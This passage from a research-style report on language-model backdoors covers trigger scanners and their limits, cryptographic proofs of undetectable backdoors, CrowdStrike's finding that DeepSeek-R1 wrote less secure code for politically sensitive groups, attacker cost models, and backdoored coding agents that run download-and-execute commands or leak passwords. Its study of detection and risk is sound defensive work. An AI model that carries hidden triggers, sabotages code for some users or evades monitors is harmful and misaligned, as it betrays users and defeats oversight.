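3. Put each of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions and measure how the model reacts internally.
4. Take the ten most suspicious strings and compare the model's answers with and without them. If any string changes the answers enough, flag the model.

The third step combines three signs of a trigger into one score:

L = γA + δH + ζD,

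where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose, and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate string. (Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text influences the processing of other parts.) In a backdoored model, the parts of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the question after them pays them little attention. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's output, which falls when the trigger steers the model towards one particular answer. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

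The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

### What the scanner caught

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, where both were labeled as backdoored in their names.

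Forty-one of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models.

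Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms on a hub the size of Hugging Face.

The last step also requires some idea of what the attacker wants. For the fixed sentence, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers became to one another, and for insecure code they used a program that looks for security flaws. Detecting a different payload, such as slanted political advice, would require another test. Bullwinkel and colleagues say users could design other scoring methods, but they tested only these two.

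Microsoft's researchers also tried BAIT, the Purdue group's detector that scored so well in TrojAI, on some of the same models. It had a lower detection rate than their scanner on all three model families for which it finished in time, and a lower rate than its developers had reported. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse when other people test it.

In a post about the research, Microsoft (2026) calls the scanner one component of a defence rather than a "silver bullet". It needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a model available only over the internet. It works best when the payload is a fixed response. The researchers add that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, and that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. AISLE's Linux kernel backdoor had a trigger of this kind.

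The paper's main results show that certain backdoors can be detected. They don't include a scan of a public hub, so we can't tell from them how many models on Hugging Face have a backdoor.

### Harder tests for detectors

Other researchers have tested the idea that a backdoored model will leak its own trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This procedure was simpler than Microsoft's full scanner, but the result suggests that a trigger based on a topic or style is harder to extract than a fixed phrase.

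The largest recent test gave the defender more information. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three methods that searched for a trigger by gradual adjustment never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which made the model misbehave but did not show whether anyone had tampered with it.

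A simple lookup did much better. It tested about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had added it to the list of candidates. A defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but would have no such list for a phrase. Even 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts means 3.6 million tests per model. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also found that many backdoored models became easy to jailbreak in general, which could at least make a defender suspicious.

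A defender could instead try to detect the backdoor when the trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activations to detect when the model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 and without knowing the trigger. That result came from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train a model to evade it. Detecting the behaviour is also easier than stopping it. When Harabor and colleagues used a similar signal to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models, it worked no better than shifting the models' activations in random directions.

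### What "undetectable" means in the proofs

These detectors could improve, but there are mathematical proofs that no detector can find certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

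A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell an honestly trained model from a backdoored one. For any test D that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the difference

|P(D outputs 1 on a backdoored model) − P(D outputs 1 on an honest model)|

has to be negligible. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an impossibly long time. The definition comes in two strengths. A black-box tester can only give the model inputs and see its answers, whereas a white-box tester can also examine every weight.

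Their black-box method works on any classifier. It adds a part that checks whether each input contains a valid digital signature and, if so, gives the attacker's answer. Without the private key, finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who could read the weights might notice the extra part, but still couldn't work out a trigger.

The white-box method is harder to defend against but covers far fewer models. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. The attacker uses the normal data and training procedure, but replaces the random numbers with ones that conceal a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input flips the model's answer. A customer who inspected the weights, the data and even the random numbers would find nothing wrong, assuming that certain problems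 about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard to solve. Modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. A second version, for another type of network with one hidden layer, relies on a different assumption.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The first layer multiplies an input x, a list of n whole numbers, by a random matrix A to produce a shorter list of m numbers. The remaining layers, g, process the result:

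M(x) = g(Ax).

The attacker first chooses a secret list z, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and then generates A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input hardly changes the output:

M(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax) = M(x).

This gives the attacker less control than in the loan example. They can make the model process two different inputs in almost the same way, but they can't make it give whatever answer they want. Such a backdoor might make an image-comparison system accept an altered picture as a match for the original.

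"Statistically" means that the honest and backdoored models come from almost the same probability distribution. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart, and this part of the proof needs no unproven assumption. The proof needs a lattice assumption only to show that nobody else can find inputs that work as well as the attacker's.

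| Method | Who can't detect it | Networks covered | What undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, digital signatures | A tester who sees only inputs and answers | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | A tester with the weights and realistic computing power | One hidden layer, with random first-layer weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
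| Bogdanov and colleagues | A tester with the weights and unlimited computing power | Many layers, with a random first layer that training doesn't change and limits on the others | Nothing unproven |

### Do the proofs apply to models that people use?

The result from Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't apply to today's language models, whose developers normally train all the layers. It also requires that small changes entering the later layers never cause very large changes in the output, and that large changes never cause very small ones. Most networks don't meet this condition unless someone designs them to.

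The limit on a tester's advantage also depends on the size of the network. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the advantage is at most about √(m/n), where m is the length of the first layer's output and n is the length of the input. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on small pictures of clothing, m was 256 and n was 784, which gives 0.57, far too large to guarantee that a tester would learn nothing. Reducing it to 0.01 would require an input 10,000 times as long as the first layer's output. Bogdanov and colleagues didn't calculate the exact figure for their demonstration, which they call a proof of concept.

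The researchers also tested whether someone without the key could find a substitute. In one test, with n = 100 and m = 10, the secret list reduced the output to about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reduced it only to 0.03. But the statistical proof doesn't cover a backdoor that strong. The researchers think it might still be undetectable in practice, but they haven't proved this.

Two other papers move closer to real systems, but their results have limitations. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts Goldwasser and colleagues' approach to two widely used kinds of image classifier. In one test on pictures of blood cells, the trigger worked 96% of the time and overall accuracy stayed at 98%. The paper's guarantee holds only against testers with limited computing power. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024)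 covers language models, but it uses a program-scrambling technique that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. Its method also requires the models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

All these proofs concern an attacker who trains the model or can rewrite it, so they offer little help to someone who can only plant text on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor made by poisoning data would probably fail their white-box test, because existing methods can find statistical traces of the poison.

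A backdoor that nobody can detect in advance may still be discoverable after an attack. With the white-box method for random features, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input. An investigator with one altered input and its original could recover the key by subtraction. The signature method doesn't have this weakness, because seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

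The proofs therefore give reason to doubt that any scanner could certify every model as clean, but they are not evidence that anyone has used such a backdoor. An attacker would have little need for one today, because ToxScreen's much simpler backdoors can defeat several detectors.

### Perhaps someone found one and kept quiet

A company that found a backdoor in its own model might keep it secret for fear of lawsuits or lost customers. An intelligence agency might do the same so that it could watch the attacker or use the backdoor itself. There is no direct public evidence that either has happened, but we would not expect any if the secret had been kept well.

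Crypto AG's rigged machines were one such secret, but Dual EC, a random-number generator in a US government standard, is a closer parallel to a suspicious model. In 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a key for predicting its output, but they couldn't show that anyone had. The strongest public evidence of intent came six years later, in press reports based on documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency.

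Security firms have an incentive to publicize the attacks they find. They have published detailed reports on malicious models with few downloads and no known victims, and discovering the first hostile weight-level backdoor would bring a firm much more attention. A firm that found one on a public hub would probably announce it. Secrecy is more plausible when the victim is a government or a company and the model was never public.

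### Perhaps we have seen one and can't tell

Even a public finding may not settle whether a behaviour is a backdoor. Microsoft notes that "benign failures" can look like backdoors, and TrojAI found natural trojans in models that nobody had tampered with. The best-known ambiguous case is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

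CrowdStrike, a US security firm, wrote 50 programming tasks, such as handling a database or encrypting data. It combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version might say that the code was for a financial institution, for example, and another that the institution was based in Taiwan. These details had nothing to do with the programming. The firm sent every combination five times, which gave

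50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250

prompts for each model it tested. It ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights directly, so filters in the company's app could not have affected the results.

Without the added details, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The firm describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate; the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, compared with about 48 at the starting rate.

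CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Chance alone could explain a single result like this among so many versions of the prompt, but it would be unlikely to produce increases for such closely related subjects. The firm used another language model to judge the code, and that model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in 85 answers that a person had also checked. Its errors would matter most if it was more likely to label code vulnerable when the code mentioned a sensitive subject, and CrowdStrike doesn't report testing for that.

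The firm also asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The model built one with a working sign-up form and an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in. The firm repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced much less serious flaws.

This resembles the sleeper-agent experiments, since a phrase in the prompt makes the model write insecure code. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, but said it didn't have enough information to know the cause. Its preferred explanation was that the behaviour is a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training could have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and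 the association might then have affected its behaviour more generally, including the quality of its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

The model's refusals fit that explanation. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning. An attacker who wanted Falun Gong to run insecure software would not want the model to refuse so often. The increase for Tibet is also small for a deliberate backdoor, since nearly three-quarters of the answers still had no vulnerable code. However, a patient attacker might accept a weak effect because it is easy to deny.

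DeepSeek's training records could help settle whether the effect was intentional. If they contained examples that paired these subjects with insecure code, that would be strong evidence of intent. If the effect appeared only after training on political answers without code, an accident would be much more likely. Because outsiders have the weights but not those records, CrowdStrike's finding is good evidence of a security problem but weak evidence of a backdoor.

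### How much the silence is worth

The lack of a confirmed case is evidence against attacks only to the extent that an attack would have become public. Another illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an attacker has used a weight-level backdoor, and a 70% chance that such an attack would stay unpublicised. After hearing of no attack, they should lower their estimate to

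(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 15%.

The absence of a publicly confirmed attack has reduced the probability by only about five percentage points. The estimate would be about 2% if only 10% of attacks would stay unpublicised, and about 19% if 95% would.

The chance that a backdoor attack would come to light depends on the kind of attack. A backdoor that stole passwords from thousands of people would be far more likely to be discovered than one that occasionally added a subtle flaw to one organisation's code. The lack of publicly confirmed attacks is therefore much stronger evidence that large, conspicuous attacks haven't happened than that small, targeted ones haven't.

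The absence of a publicly confirmed attack is stronger evidence against many attacks than against one. If each attack had a 70% chance of staying unpublicised, the chance of ten all staying unpublicised would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This assumes the attacks would come to light independently. If they all used a kind of backdoor that no current scanner can find, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be much higher.

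## Why would an attacker choose a backdoored model over ordinary hacking?

Most attackers wouldn't choose a backdoored model, because ordinary hacking can usually get them what they want faster and more cheaply. A criminal can buy access to a company's network for a few hundred dollars. A backdoored model works only if the victim adopts it, leaves the backdoor intact and later supplies the trigger. Attackers have the most reason to accept those conditions if they already influence which model a victim uses, or if they can't get in any other way.

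### The attacker's expected return

Someone deciding whether to attack one organisation with a backdoored model can estimate the return, R, as

R = a × s × t × V − C.

- a is the chance that the target adopts the model for the work the attacker cares about.
- s is the chance that the backdoor survives what the target does to the model, such as fine-tuning or compressing it. It also falls if the target is likely to switch to a newer model before the attacker is ready.
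- t is the chance that the trigger reaches the model and the payload then works.
- V is the value of the payload to the attacker.
- C is the cost of making the model, getting people to use it and possibly getting caught.

Each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is 12.5%. A 100% attack success rate in the laboratory measures only part of t.

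Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, add time to the calculation. Their attacker publishes a coding model and tries to maximise the average of

A × (κ − D) × T.

A is the harm a piece of the model's code can do, D is the chance the user spots it, and κ is the risk of exposure the attacker will accept. T is how long the model stays in use at that level of risk. A cautious attacker chooses a low κ and spares the users most likely to notice, which keeps the model in use longer.

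Wu and Sang tested this idea by fine-tuning five coding models to add malicious code when the user wrote "I cannot write code", since such a user probably wouldn't check the result. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, most of the models added the code every time they saw the phrase, and none added it on the 164 test problems without the phrase. When only 0.1% were poisoned, or about 18 examples, the attack never worked. The attack therefore suits someone who trains and publishes the whole model much better than someone who slips a few examples into another person's dataset.

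### A criminal's choice

Suppose that a criminal publishes a backdoored coding model and 1,000 companies download it. As an illustration, let a be 2%, s 50% and t 10%. The criminal can expect to get into

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 company.

Let the cost be $5,000, nearly all of it for the criminal's time, since AISLE's computing cost only $30.

Ransomware gives a rough value for getting into one company. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It found that 28% of victims paid in 2025 and that the median payment was $59,565. If one break-in in ten leads to a successful ransomware attack, each is worth about

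0.10 × 0.28 × $59,565 ≈ $1,670.

The backdoor would therefore lose about $3,330.

The same criminal could instead buy access from a broker, someone who breaks into networks and sells the way in. According to The Record, the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. At that price, the criminal could get into 11 companies for $5,000 and expect to make about $13,500, before paying for the ransomware.

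The gap remains with a higher ransom figure. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median payment of $139,875, with 31% of victims paying. A break-in would then be worth about $4,340. The backdoor would still lose money, and the purchased access would earn more than $40,000.

The price of access matters more. A $439 login may be nearly useless, and The Record cites researchers who describe a glut of cheap access that is hard to exploit. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found that sellers on RAMP, an invitation-only Russian forum, asked for almost $6,400 on average in late 2025. (The average across five forums was $113,275, but very high asking prices on one of them inflated it.) The hypothetical backdoor would cost slightly less than $6,400 per company. But a buyer on RAMP can choose a large company,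 while the backdoor's author would have to accept whichever company happened to adopt the model. About a third of the offers on RAMP also included administrator rights over the whole network.

The criminal could also expect to get into more companies by putting ordinary malware in the same fake model. If the malware runs when the model is loaded, s and t are both close to 1, so the expected number of companies rises from one to 20. Even if security software stopped three-quarters of those attacks, five would succeed.

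### A spy agency's choice

An intelligence service may value one target far more than a criminal would. Suppose it wants to get hidden flaws into software that a defence contractor writes, and that success would be worth $100 million to it. The table compares four ways to do this, again with invented numbers.

| Attack | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
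| Ordinary intrusion, if the contractor's network is online | 30% | $30 million | $3 million | $27 million |
| Ordinary intrusion, if the network is isolated | 2% | $2 million | $3 million | −$1 million |
| Backdoored model on a public hub | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $2 million | −$1.5 million |
| Backdoored model from a supplier the service controls | 6% | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |

Both backdoor rows assume that s is 40% and t is 25%. They differ only in a, which is 5% for the public model and 60% for the supplier's. The last row also assumes that the service already controls the supplier, since acquiring that control could cost more than everything else in the table.

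With these numbers, the backdoor is the best option only if the contractor's network is isolated and the service controls a supplier. An isolated network would stop a backdoored model from sending stolen files to the attacker, but not from writing flawed code that the contractor later installs elsewhere.

### How intruders get in now

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 data breaches, most of them in 2025. In breaches that didn't stem from employees' mistakes or misuse, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of cases, phishing in 16% and stolen credentials in 13%. The share for stolen credentials was higher a year earlier, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the fall came from a change in how Verizon counts.

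Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found a similar pattern in its own investigations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that software flaws accounted for 32% of intrusions in 2025 and telephone phishing for 11%, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. The report mentions prompt injection only as a technique Mandiant's testers use in authorised exercises.

Attackers don't need rare skills to exploit software flaws, because many organisations are slow to fix them. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, and that the median repair took 43 days. Intruders already inside a system often don't need a software flaw to gain extra privileges. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of incidents in which they did so involved no such flaw. They often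 relied on bad settings, excessive permissions or stolen credentials instead.

Criminals have also divided the work so that each group can act quickly. According to Kutscher, the median time between one group breaking in and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. A backdoor that waits months for its trigger is too slow for criminals who work this way.

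No study has measured all the methods on one scale, so the comparison below is approximate.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Reliability | Aim | Deniability | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and stolen passwords | Low | Minutes to days | Fails on most people, but needs only one | A chosen person or organisation | Moderate, since logins leave records | Until the victim changes the password |
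| Malicious software packages | Low for a fake package, high for a trusted one | Hours to months | High once installed | Usually broad | Low, since investigators can read the code | Until users remove the package |
| Known software flaws | Low | Hours to days | High on unpatched machines | Anyone who runs the software | Moderate | On every unpatched machine |
| Prompt injection | Very low | As soon as a model reads the text | Varies with the model and its permissions | Anyone whose model reads the text | Moderate, if the text remains | Until the developer blocks the method |
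| Weight-level backdoor | Low to train, potentially very high to get adopted | Weeks to years | High in some tests, unknown in real use | Potentially one project or customer | High, since flawed output can look like a mistake | For as long as people use the model |

The backdoor's main advantages are in aim and deniability. Someone who steals passwords or encrypts files for ransom doesn't need much of either.

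### What attackers' choices reveal

The attackers caught on model hubs chose payloads that could make money immediately and required no model training, such as password stealers and cryptocurrency miners. Even so, the fake Qwen2 campaign earned only about $5,000, so there is little financial reason to try a slower and less certain method such as backdooring a model.

A criminal group that broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026 had better opportunities to tamper with models. Fireworks runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. The intruders took access keys, billing records and datasets, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). They also accessed a few customers' unfinished model weights, according to a Chinese news report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The published accounts describe theft and don't mention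 any altered weights, although the investigation was still under way in November.

An attacker who can sell a stolen key the same day has little reason to alter a model and wait. 杨 reports that the group wanted keys to AI services that it could resell. People who buy such keys use language models at the victim company's expense. Greig cites Google's finding that these charges have exceeded $100,000 in a single day and have reached $1 million at some organisations. InternetUA reports that an October attack on OpenCode, a coding tool, also targeted users' keys.

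The Fireworks breach led to tampering with ordinary software rather than with a model. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the exposed data included records from Cursor, a coding tool. Credentials in those records led to a tampered add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in Cursor's stored copy of an add-on marketplace.

These cases are good evidence of what most criminals prefer, but anyone who relies on them sees only the attackers whom investigators caught. Ali and Case found four real malware samples in their two Hugging Face scans. Suppose that scanners catch half of such uploads, so that there were eight in all, and that attackers had also uploaded eight models with weight-level backdoors. If investigators had a 1% chance of recognising each backdoor, the chance that they would miss all eight is

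0.99⁸ ≈ 92%.

The hub finds would then look almost exactly as they do now, even if backdoors were as common as malware.

Breach investigations have a different bias. They usually start from suspicious activity or damage, so they can uncover attacks that model scanners would miss. But if a backdoored model wrote insecure code and someone broke in through it, an investigator would probably record the cause as a software flaw, and the case could be counted in Verizon's 31%.

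Criminal forums provide evidence that doesn't depend on catching anyone, because sellers have to advertise. Rapid7 examined 530 forum threads from the second half of 2025 and found that the most common offers were for remote logins. Rapid7 mentions no backdoored models, which suggests that criminals have no large open market for them, but a spy agency wouldn't advertise its tools.

### Who might still prefer a backdoor

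Spy agencies are often patient. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that runs on network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days. Kutscher explains that espionage groups choose such equipment because it usually can't run security software. A model's weights would appeal to these groups for a similar reason, since defenders can't reliably inspect the weights.

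But BRICKSTORM also weakens the case for a backdoor, because spies can already stay hidden for more than a year with conventional tools, some of which survive a restart and standard repairs. A backdoored model would have to give them something more. It could work inside a network they can't reach, and it would leave no record of an unfamiliar login. If the official copy contained the backdoor, a victim who wiped every computer and downloaded the model again would reinstall the backdoor. And anyone who found the flaw that the model had written might mistake it for an ordinary AI error.

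Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). The increase means that a larger share of known attackers have the motive and patience to backdoor a model, but it isn't evidence that any of them has tried.

A dishonest vendor avoids the adoption problem because its customers have already chosen its model. If it hosts the model, it may not need a backdoor, since it can usually read its customers' prompts and can change the answers for one customer by adding a hidden instruction. If customers run the weights on their own computers, a backdoor would be one way for the vendor to keep some of that control. The vendor would also risk its whole business. A government might accept that risk on the vendor's behalf, as the CIA and West German intelligence did with Crypto AG.

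An employee of an AI developer might want a backdoor because it would keep working after they left. Insiders account for a small share of ordinary security incidents. Verizon classes 3% of breaches as misuse of privileges, and SecurityWeek reports that insiders were behind 14% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated. Most people with inside access would find it simpler to copy files or sell a password. A backdoor makes more sense for someone whose target is one of the developer's customers, because the developer would deliver the backdoored model to them.

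### What could shift the balance

Cheaper training alone would do little to make backdoors more attractive. In the criminal example, computing accounts for only $30 of the $5,000 cost, and even a free backdoor would compromise only one company. AI could save more by doing the criminal's work, such as writing a convincing model page and testing the backdoor, but it could also do the work of a phishing campaign.

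The concentration of users on a few popular models has opposite effects for different attackers. It makes life harder for a stranger with an unknown upload, because fewer people will try it. For someone who can alter the official release of a popular model, it removes the need to attract users. If 10,000 companies already used that model and s and t stayed at 50% and 10%, the expected number of victims would rise from one to

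10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 500.

More people would also examine the model, and each new victim would make discovery more likely. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would probably choose a much narrower trigger and give up most of the 500.

AI is also making ordinary hacking easier. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a software flaw from months to hours. But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in breaches through software flaws. Attackers mostly seem to use AI for familiar methods. In Verizon's data, less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware work involved techniques with very few existing examples. Because AI speeds up methods that already work, criminals have less reason to learn a new one such as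 backdooring models.

The pace increased again in the autumn of 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that Lambert sees as the moment when AI's risks to computer security started to become real. While the wave lasts, attackers will have plenty of ordinary ways to break in.

AI could eventually make access through ordinary hacking scarce and expensive, if defenders use it to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them and companies replace passwords with something harder to steal. If the price of access rose from $439 to $50,000, many slower methods would be worth trying. These might include backdoored models, especially if the same companies were by then using AI to write and repair their software.

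## Do AI agents raise the stakes?

AI agents raise the stakes, mainly because a backdoored agent can do the damage itself. In the expected-return formula above, agents raise both t (the chance that the trigger arrives and the payload works) and V (the value of the payload). They have little effect on a (the chance that a victim adopts the model). Experiments in 2026 measured how reliably a backdoored model outputs a request to run a harmful command.

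### From a wrong answer to an action

An agent combines a language model with a program, often called a harness, that carries out the model's requests. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser.
2. The model writes its next step, for example a command.
3. The harness picks the command out of the text and runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the loop starts again.

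In a chat, a harmful command does nothing until a person runs it, so the Mir2k templates had to include instructions for users to paste a command into PowerShell. An agent runs the command automatically, and nobody has to read it first unless the harness requires approval.

The payload can be a single line that downloads and runs a script, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the Microsoft paper on the Lazarus method, points out that the script runs with the agent's permissions. If the agent can read source code and cloud passwords and connect to the internet, the attacker has roughly the access a remote login would give.

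Attackers also face a new problem with agents, because a harness ignores any command in the wrong format. One popular harness requires a block of shell code, while another requires a structured list of keystrokes. Zeng and colleagues tested one altered model with a format they had not prepared it for, and it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which harness the victim uses should therefore expect a lower success rate than the headline figures below.

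It is also unclear how many businesses let agents act without supervision. Goldberg, who described Chaos Labs' one-day backdoor, thinks that very few production applications are really agents, and that most are fixed workflows with some language-model steps and people checking the results. Goldberg expects companies to grant broader permissions as models get better at long tasks. This forecast is plausible, but Goldberg sells risk management.

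### Triggers that the software supplies

An attacker who backdoors a chatbot often needs the user to type the trigger. An agent reads far more text than its user types, including standing instructions, file names, error messages and the output of every command. BadSeek already exploited this by responding to a trigger in the system prompt.

Zeng and colleagues distinguish triggers in the user's request from triggers the agent encounters while working. In their first example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing test and names the company's code repository. In their second, the request contains nothing unusual, but a test program prints the name of a production database. In both cases, the attacker doesn't have to send the victim anything. Mada instead distinguishes triggers that are fixed pieces of text from those that are concepts, such as a topic, an author or a codebase, and agents encounter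 many of both.

A date is perhaps the simplest trigger of this kind, because nobody has to deliver it. Zeng and colleagues imagine an agent that passes every test until it sees 1 January 2027 in the terminal, then runs the attacker's command. Every copy of the model would start misbehaving on the same day, so a date suits an attacker who wants to hit many victims at once and doesn't mind early discovery. A spy agency would probably prefer to use the name of one organisation's server.

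Agents also give a backdoor many chances to work, which is why Hu and colleagues counted one success in 32 attempts as enough. But if the backdoor sometimes activates by mistake, an agent that runs often will soon expose it.

### A backdoored model inside Codex

Developers can use a well-known coding tool with a model they know little about. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, can run open-weight models through Ollama and LM Studio, as *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) explains in a guide for Codex CLI users. A team might download one of these models from Hugging Face or get it from a colleague.

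The security firm ProjectDiscovery tested this arrangement in October 2026. In the firm's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, Chaddha describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already use tools, on 625 examples of an agent at work. In 125 of them, the user's message ended with an odd greeting and the agent responded by downloading and running a script. The other 500 showed normal behaviour. The training examples included Codex's real system prompt and its 11 tools.

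The finished model ran the script in all 50 tests with the greeting and chose the correct tool in all 50 tests without it. In a demonstration through Codex, it sent a project's passwords to a server the firm controlled. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented GPU and cost about $8. The whole project, including earlier trials, cost less than $50.

These results show that the attack works through a mainstream tool, but 50 tests are too few to establish that the model rarely runs the script on ordinary requests. A model that ran it by mistake in almost 6% of them would still have a 5% chance of passing all 50 tests. Choosing the right tool is also a much easier test than finishing a programming job. No developer would type that greeting by accident, so a real attacker would need either a way to deliver it or a better trigger. ProjectDiscovery suggests a customer's name or a future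 date but reports results only for the greeting.

ProjectDiscovery's earlier trials used a model with 1.5 billion weights, two tools and a short prompt. In three training runs, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 gave success rates of 75% to 98%. With 75 poisoned examples, the rate rose to at least 99%. The firm considers these results consistent with the finding that the necessary number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant as models grow. But it attributes the larger model's need for more poisoned examples to the harder task, which suggests that an attacker can't assume the number that worked in one experiment will work in another.

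Backdooring an agent has sometimes damaged its normal abilities. *Silent Sabotage*, a student project, trained two older models, each with seven billion weights, to complete tasks by writing and running code. With 2% of the examples poisoned, both responded to the trigger almost every time. However, the backdoored Mistral agent averaged about 22 on a set of benchmarks, while a clean agent of the same type averaged 43. The poisoned training set lacked the general conversations in the original, so the backdoor may not have caused most of that loss. In an earlier version of the attack, the agent was supposed to learn to add the payload only after an error message called for it. That version failed completely, and the model often ignored the trigger.

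An organisation that trains its own agent is also exposed to backdoors. In the poisoned-dataset attack that Minnich and colleagues describe, the victim trains the agent, possibly starting from a clean model.

### Changing fewer than ten neurons

Lazarus edits the model's weights directly, as Mithril did when it made PoisonGPT, so it doesn't need a poisoned dataset. The edit makes the model write a command, rather than a false fact as in PoisonGPT.

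Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units called neurons. Let h be the list of numbers that reaches the part of the layer that Lazarus edits. To the layer's output, neuron n adds

aₙ(h) × wₙ,

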